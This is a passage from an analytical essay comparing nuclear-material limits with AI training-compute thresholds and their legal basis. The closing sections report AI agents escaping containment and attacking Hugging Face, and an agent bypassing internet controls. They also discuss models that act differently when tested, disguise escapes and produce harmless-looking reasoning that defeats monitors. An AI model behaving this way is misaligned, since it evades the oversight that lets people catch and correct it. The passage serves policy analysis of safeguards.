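The importance of the exact figure is easiest to see by comparing two lots of fresh uranium on either side of it, each weighing 100 kg:

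| | 19.75 percent | 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 19.75 kg | 20 kg |
| Share of enrichment work done | About 90 percent | About 90 percent |
| Significant quantities | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| IAEA goal for detecting diversion | One year | One month |
| Guarding category | II | I |

A thief or a weapons programme would hardly care which of the two lots it had.

The exact position of the 20 percent line mattered little for Iran's main stockpile, because uranium at 60 percent would count as highly enriched whether the line were at 12 percent or at 40. The arguments over Iran have been about access, intentions and the 2015 limits, and did not depend on whether 20 percent was exactly the right boundary.

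The exact position of the line matters a great deal for reactor fuel, because designers chose an enrichment a quarter of a percentage point below 20 percent to stay under the limit. A sharp limit on a hazard that changes gradually works tolerably well while most cases lie far from it, but the limit itself gives people a reason to move right up to it. A new ceiling at 12 percent would probably result in a great deal of fuel enriched to 11.9 percent.

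One way to soften the step is to bring back a limit on quantity. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, proposes that any quantity of HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 should have protection similar to Category I. The amounts of uranium-235 that would require the strictest guarding are:

| Enrichment | Present rules | Lyman's proposal |
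|---|---|---|
| 20 percent or more | 5 kg | 5 kg |
| 10 to under 20 percent | Never | About 20 kg |
| Under 10 percent | Never | Never |

The threshold of 20 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to about 101 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. The largest research reactor core in Hafstad's memorandum, with 5.75 kg of uranium-235, would be well below it. A power reactor core with 1,000 kg of uranium at that enrichment would contain almost ten times the threshold amount.

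Lyman based the figure on public data and computer codes, so it is open to the same doubts as the 12 percent estimate. An error would matter less, though. If 20 kg is too strict, some companies will pay for guards they don't need, whereas an enrichment ceiling that is too low would rule out whole types of reactor. The proposal addresses theft but not diversion, because a state that wants to divert its own fuel also commands the guards.

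The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security proposal of June 2026 does not adopt a Category I threshold for HALEU. Lyman's version would still have a step at 10 percent enrichment, because 20 kg would trigger the requirement just above that line and no amount would trigger it below. The critical mass is much larger at 10 percent than at 20 percent, so putting a material on the wrong side of the line would matter less there.

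## Training-compute thresholds and where their numbers came from, 2022 to 2026

Governments that want to regulate the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before they are finished. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The legal thresholds are powers of ten, where 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros and 10²⁴ is ten times as much.

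### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares its predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

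training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of one that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

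That is just under 10²⁵, the threshold at which European Union (EU) law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer would cross the threshold by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens, or a model with 111 billion parameters on the same text.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 15 days to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

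Both methods can mislead an outsider. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, above it. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at half the H100's peak speed, that comes to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50% more than the first figure. Outsiders have to guess the chips' actual speed, which DeepSeek can look up.

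The Commission accepts any method that the company judges accurate to within 30 percent. A model with an estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could therefore be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. An error of that size would be far too large for plutonium accounting, but it matters less here because training runs have grown so fast. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows 30 percent in about ten weeks.

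### Which operations count

The formula covers the main training run, called pre-training. Developers then improve the model in other ways, and the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, counts the "cumulative" compute of everything done before release that is meant to make the model more capable. If a company generates 100 practice examples, keeps the best ten for training and does not publish the data, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100.

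A company can exclude from its total the compute used for safety testing and for failed experiments that only taught its staff something. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the company can also exclude the compute used to train the parent. This exclusion is generous, because the smaller model can gain some of the parent's abilities without the parent's compute counting toward its total.

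Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They note that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute. They also argue that constant recounting would be impractical, because different companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The practical argument still holds, but the 1 percent figure is out of date. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so counting only pre-training would now miss more of the total.

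### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about the training, report how the model is secured, share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
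| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | In use as a non-binding indicator |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

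A company may exceed any of these thresholds if it accepts the duties that come with doing so, just as a state may own more than a significant quantity of plutonium on the same condition.

In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has crossed or will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts.

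For the other duties, the threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The company can present evidence that its model lacks these capabilities, but it bears the burden of proof and must carry out the duties while it waits for a decision. Promising safeguards does not rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

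The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on its capabilities, number of users or access to tools. The guarding table for nuclear material allows similar discretion for spent fuel, but the EU's discretion applies to every model near the threshold.

The lower EU threshold of 10²³ FLOP is looser still. A model trained only to transcribe speech can use ten times that much compute and fall outside the rules, because it does too few things to count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission, companies that modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model.

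The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. It did not delay the duties for the largest models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. In November, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still described the duties for general-purpose models as applying.

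The two American state laws combine compute with a test of company size. Under California's SB 53, every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The New York legislature first passed its law with a test of training cost, set at more than $100 million, instead of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that added the revenue test and brought the law closer to California's in other ways. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

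### How officials chose the numbers

The first important limits on AI computing applied to chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both processing and data-transfer speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. Reactor designers had similarly settled on 19.75 percent enrichment to stay below the 20 percent limit. In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-transfer test.

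President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for AI models. It gave no reason for this figure, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined something better. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the largest model publicly known at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The threshold was about five times higher, so it would apply to the next generation of models. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It did not explain this figure either, but the reason was presumably concern about biological weapons.

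President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 had already used the order's main threshold, 10²⁶, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept it.

In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the number was chosen "to capture the most advanced models" and adds that training at this level cost tens of millions of euros. The EU threshold therefore covered the leading models of the day, unlike the threshold in the American order, which was set just above them.

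The European Commission explained in more detail how it derived its lower threshold. The AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. To convert this parameter count into training compute, the Commission looked at eight widely used models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so it chose 10²³ FLOP as a typical value.

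The largest of these models used the least training compute, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest was trained on 36 trillion tokens and exceeded the threshold. A limit on parameters would have put the largest model above the line and the smallest below it.

The draft guidelines had proposed 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows in a comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the number tenfold after deciding that some of the models used to set the draft figure, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the law should cover. This is a sensible way to decide who has to complete the paperwork, but it doesn't use evidence about how dangerous the models are.

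None of these official explanations cites a test in which models became dangerous at a particular amount of compute. The compute thresholds have no equivalent of the critical experiments behind the 0.76 kg limit for uranium-235 in solution. They are more like the 20 percent enrichment line, which officials based on the reactors they wanted to export.

### Whether the EU should raise its threshold

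A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models goes out of date as models grow. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs increase tenfold in about 20 months. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It can do so through a delegated act, a shorter procedure than passing a new law.

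Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (MLex, 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. In October, the European Commission's research arm published studies proposing a series of thresholds for systemic-risk models (Bertuzzi, *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

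Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months. The published text of Article 51 still gives 10²⁵.

Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. One reason to raise it is that cheaper computing brings smaller companies above a fixed line, and another is that experience may show that models just above the line are fairly harmless. But developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons made both points, saying that many models probably exceed the threshold and that DeepSeek has come close to the leaders with less compute.

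The Commission's stated reason favours raising the threshold, because the law targets whichever models are most advanced. A model could therefore leave the systemic-risk class without becoming any safer, only because others had overtaken it. The Commission partly justifies this by saying that society may adapt to a given level of capability over time. That may be true of some risks, such as fake images, but it would need checking for each one. It is a poor argument for reclassifying a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

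### The case for compute

The main argument for compute is that regulators can use it early. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run those tests until the model exists. The number of users is also unknown until release. A company knows its planned compute before training starts because it has to reserve the chips. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also says that laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, "albeit imperfectly".

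Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares most universities and small companies. The threshold is harder to evade than many legal tests, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will usually get a less capable model. Outsiders can also partly check how much compute a developer used, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if it never sees the model. Checking undeclared training is harder, and the Commission's research arm lists it among the open problems in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

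Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify which models to examine. They don't think it should determine which safeguards a model finally needs, since it is only a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Existing laws mostly use compute in this limited way.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues drew a further argument from the chip supply in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A chip, unlike an algorithm or a dataset, can be in only one place at a time. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. A government that wanted to know who could train a very large model would therefore have only a few companies to ask.

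### Comparisons with fissile material

Several authors have compared chips with uranium and plutonium because chips can be counted and have few makers. Most of these authors are interested in verification, which means checking that a country or company keeps a promise.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. The method resembles the inspection of plutonium cans. If a country has secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. But they have to know where all the chips are, so Shavit also proposes tracking them from the factory.

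In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms agreements, but only if governments prepare well in advance. For example, they would need inspection methods that do not expose commercial or military secrets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses the nuclear comparison mainly to address theft and smuggling. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, so that terrorists and hostile smaller states can't obtain them. Their proposals include export licences, physical inspections and chips that can confirm their own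 location. To restrain rival great powers, they rely instead on each side's ability to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, proposed a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike the existing laws, the agreement would set a ceiling on training compute, low enough to forbid GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter model, which is more than six times over the limit.

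The draft would also require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single hidden group just below the cutoff would be of little use for a forbidden run. A hundred such groups could reach that total in about two weeks if their owner linked them efficiently. The low thresholds for guarding plutonium address the same problem of small amounts adding up.

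The draft sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the largest existing models, because the researchers think nobody knows how much further training can safely go. They do not claim that training becomes dangerous at 10²⁴ FLOP, and they expect to need lower limits as training methods improve.

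## Whether training compute can bound AI hazards as mass bounds a chain reaction

A tank with less than 0.76 kg of uranium-235 in a uniform water solution can't go critical, as long as nothing around it reflects neutrons better than a thick layer of water. An equivalent limit for AI would guarantee that, under stated conditions, a model trained with fewer than some number of operations could not do serious harm. The training-compute thresholds in American and European law don't guarantee this. The uranium limit was possible because a physical law connects mass to the chain reaction and critical masses don't change over time. Experimenters could also measure the critical mass, with errors small enough to subtract from the result.

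### From operations to abilities

For a given material, shape and surroundings, mass determines the neutron multiplication factor, k, and the hazard is a k above 1. Training compute also has a fairly regular relationship with how well a model predicts text, but text prediction is several steps away from any harm.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that, at a high level, growing computing power drives progress in machine intelligence. Developers track that progress partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means that the model gave more probability to the tokens that actually came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki gave the logarithm of this measure for several models, tested on the company's own computer code. The second column here converts his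 figures into the average probability given to the right token (a geometric average, assuming natural logarithms):

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What models at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37 percent | Converse fluently |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40 percent | Reason usefully in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45 percent | Advanced work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
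| About 0.76 | 47 percent | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 (expected) | 50 to 51 percent | Unknown |

The probability rises by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Nuclear engineers would be in a similar position if they could calculate k to two decimal places but didn't know which value starts a chain reaction.

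Training compute is tied less directly to harm than to capability, because harm also depends on who can use the model and for what. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help the software's owner or a thief.

### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

Training compute does not even reliably rank models by ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed that trend.

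Epoch AI's explanation is that developers changed how they divide their compute. They had typically spent 100 times as much on pre-training as on the post-training that follows. Around September 2024 they found better ways to use post-training to teach models to reason, which let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get about the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

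A threshold set between the two models' compute would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

Compute still mattered. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI post-trained a smaller model because it was short of time, data and compute for experiments. Epoch AI also expected the next main model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Developers could not keep improving models through post-training with so little added compute. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and any further growth would then add heavily to the total.

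More compute makes a better model if everything else stays the same. A mass limit applies only under stated conditions, such as a set amount of water in the uranium, but a compute threshold includes no condition on how well the developer uses the computing operations.

### How fast a threshold drifts

Algorithmic progress is the discovery of ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP for some ability today, the requirement falls like this:

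| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

If critical masses shrank at even the slowest of these rates, the 0.76 kg limit would have to fall to 84 grams within two years. In reality, reviewers are now checking the American criticality limits for small corrections, decades after the first measurements.

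*The Closing Window* concludes that a government must keep lowering its threshold to keep catching models with the same dangerous ability, and that clusters too small to monitor will eventually be able to train such models. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At half their peak speed, 16 chips would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, after two years they could match the result in about 13 months. If it improved sixtyfold each year, they could do so in about four days. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute-based controls will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

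Efficiency gains need compute too, because researchers find them by running experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress. This effect helps a treaty that caps how much compute developers have, but does little for present laws, which only attach duties to large training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments. EU law excludes some experiments from a model's compute total, so some of the compute used to find the efficiency gains that make a threshold obsolete doesn't count toward it.

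### Adding compute after training

A developer or user can also make a trained model more capable by letting it do more work on each question. Inference is the running of a finished model, and inference compute is what that takes. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose it solves a certain problem once in 100 tries, each try is independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is then

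1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 1 percent for one try, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for about 460. The training compute is the same in each case.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing legal threshold depends on training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. Adding water to dry uranium oxide similarly lowers the mass needed for a chain reaction, so the oxide's 88 kg limit applies only while it stays dry. A law that counts only training compute has no equivalent condition on how the model is run.

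The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), points out that a model at GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times more inference compute because performance eventually stops improving, though he adds that companies are quickly finding ways past these plateaus. Repeated tries also help much less when no program can identify a good answer.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that distillation separates the abilities of the model in use from the training run that first produced them. If a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on its outputs, the smaller model may have many of the parent's abilities and still fall well under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The same problem arises when a large model generates training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's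 total should then include the compute used to train the large one, but leaves the question open.

Someone has to train the parent model first, so a regulator who watches the largest training runs will see new abilities arrive, but may have little time before they spread. Epoch AI found that open models able to run on a personal computer trailed the best models by a year or less. Many people can therefore soon run such models without anyone's permission, although training many of those models probably took far more compute than one computer could supply.

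People can also modify a trained model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. The EU's duties for companies that modify a model start when the modification uses a third of the original training compute, so most fine-tuning falls far below the threshold.

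### Missing measurements at the dangerous point

In critical experiments, physicists used the rising neutron count to judge how close they were to k = 1. AI developers also test models during training, but they have no comparable measure that rises before a dangerous ability appears.

The tests may also misrepresent how a model behaves in use, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. OpenAI advises developers to track this awareness, which Pachocki expects to increase as perplexity falls. Measurements of uranium solution don't have this problem, because the solution cannot recognise that it is being tested.

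Overshooting can also do more damage with AI than it did in the shielded critical experiments. In July 2026, a cybersecurity test meant to measure a hazard caused harm outside the laboratory when the OpenAI agents taking part attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the incident showed why developers should not rely on isolation alone.

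Without a measured danger point, nobody can calculate a safety margin for AI as criticality specialists do when they validate a computer code. Developers can estimate the error in counting operations, for which the European Commission accepts 30 percent, but not the error in assuming that models below 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless, because there is no agreed true value to compare that threshold with.

Even a margin for drift alone would be unwieldy. To stay ahead of two years of progress, officials would have to divide the compute threshold by 9 at the lowest estimate and by 3,600 at the highest. By contrast, the criticality standard sets the limit for highly enriched uranium in solution about 6 percent below the critical mass.

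### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the main early case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Heim and Koessler responded to this kind of objection by proposing that compute be used only as a first filter. *Beyond Training* expresses scepticism about what thresholds cover but still describes them as useful for that purpose.

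The reply is sound, because a compute threshold can work as a filter without a physical law linking compute to hazard. If crossing the threshold leads to testing rather than a ban, the developer of a harmless model above it loses some time and money. Missing dangerous models below the threshold is the more serious failure, since nobody has to test them.

How many leading models a compute threshold covers depends on where it is set. Epoch AI reported that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of these models used less than about 6 × 10²⁵. The EU threshold would have covered GPT-4 and anything of similar size, but the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York would have excluded most of the best models of that period.

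Regulators could lower the threshold over time to keep up with gains in training efficiency, but it would then stop singling out the most powerful models and sparing smaller developers. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ in about two and a half years, and the EU already uses 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The EU's legal test, meanwhile, pushes the threshold up, because it is tied to the most advanced models, which keep improving.

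Other proposals combine compute with something else. Ord suggests covering every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, as well as models above a lower line such as 10²⁴ if post-training has taught them to benefit from heavy inference. This would be fairly easy to apply, because a developer knows what post-training it has done. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a single score:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

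If training and inference compute have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in inference compute offsets a hundredfold cut in training compute, as in the example from *Beyond Training*. But someone would have to measure the weights, which may differ between tasks and change as methods improve. The amount of inference also depends on the user and may be unknown when the developer starts training. Cloud companies can see heavy use and could check customers' identities, at least until models become small enough to run elsewhere.

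OpenAI would measure the model itself rather than the compute used to train it. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. These limits would account for efficiency gains in pre-training, because a model that scores 0.76 is treated the same however much compute it took to get there. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, whose personal opinion is that perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute".

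However, perplexity does not reflect most of what happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as almost equally capable. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a company divides text into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date. OpenAI accepts in *People must remain in control of the future* that perplexity needs to be used with other evaluations and that applying the standards will take some judgement. Also, before training starts, a developer can plan its compute but can only forecast perplexity.

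On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, the absorber that operators push into a reactor to slow it down. But a control rod lowers k, the gain per generation, while a waiting period leaves that gain unchanged and makes each generation last longer. The wait is more like the delayed neutrons that give reactor operators time to react. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations could follow one another in a year. Enforcing this rule doesn't require knowing how compute relates to danger, but inspectors do need to know what a model is being used for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects to such speed limits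 because a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

### The closer resemblance to weapon-material limits

All these contrasts are with criticality limits. The numbers for weapon material are less firmly based, because they also depend on how skilled the person using the material is:

| | Criticality limits | Significant quantities and the 20 percent line | Compute thresholds |
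|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the hazard | Mass and conditions determine k | Physics, plus an assumed level of skill | Compute improves prediction, with abilities hard to foresee |
| Change over time | None under fixed conditions | Should tighten as skill spreads | Needed compute falls 3 to 60 times a year |
| Tests at the dangerous point | Published critical experiments | Weapons work, largely classified | Tests of models, with no agreed danger point |
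| Known error | About 6 percent of mass for uranium in solution | No published figure | 30 percent in counting, unknown for the hazard |

The Natural Resources Defense Council arrived at 1 kg of plutonium, rather than the IAEA's 8 kg, largely because it assumed a more skilled designer. Algorithmic progress similarly lets a more skilled developer do more with the same number of operations. The dispute over reactor fuel enriched to just below 20 percent is also partly about what a capable state could do with it.

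The two kinds of drift differ greatly in speed. Cochran and Paine complained about values that had fallen behind designers' skill over some forty years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls eightfold in 23 months.

Physics also limits how far this drift can go for uranium. Below about 5.4 percent enrichment, no amount of the metal can sustain a fast chain reaction, whatever the design. Nobody has found a corresponding minimum amount of compute for a dangerous ability. Pachocki similarly says that perplexity must stop falling somewhere above zero, because text is partly unpredictable, but that nobody knows where.

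Uranium just below an enrichment limit and a model just below a compute threshold may also both need little further work to become dangerous, which counts against relying on either limit alone. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already been through about 97 percent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Fine-tuning a model just below a compute threshold for a harmful purpose may take less than 1 percent more compute.

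### What double contingency would require

If developers can't tell from training compute that a model is harmless, they have to rely more on safeguards. The double contingency principle, applied to AI, would require that no single failure of training, isolation or monitoring could let a model do serious harm.

OpenAI published safety guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover training models to act as intended, containing them, and monitoring what they do. Before a run, the training team would write a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had recommended borrowing the method from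 industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for those industries is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out fully would be a great improvement. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was conducting frontier training without live internet access.

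The first of the principle's three conditions is that a failure be unlikely. OpenAI's agents got out of their restrictions in July, and in September another agent used a gap in the company's internet controls to query a public chatbot. After two breaches in about three months, OpenAI could not claim in a safety case that containment was unlikely to fail until it had shown that its rebuilt system was much better.

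OpenAI has proposed that if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. This would make it harder for two failures to happen at the same time.

The hardest part is making the safeguards fail independently. If isolation fails in one run out of 100 and monitoring misses one escape in 100, both fail in one run out of 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But if one in ten isolation failures comes from something that also defeats the monitor, such as the model's skill at disguising what it is doing, both fail in about one run out of 920. Improving the monitor's performance on ordinary escapes would then hardly help.

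A single cause could weaken several AI safeguards at once. A more capable model may be better at both getting through a gap in the network and hiding the attempt. A monitor built from a closely related model may share its blind spots. If automated graders reward harmless-looking reasoning, a model may learn to write it, which would weaken both the safety tests and the monitor. To prevent this, OpenAI's guidelines keep the model's step-by-step reasoning from the graders.

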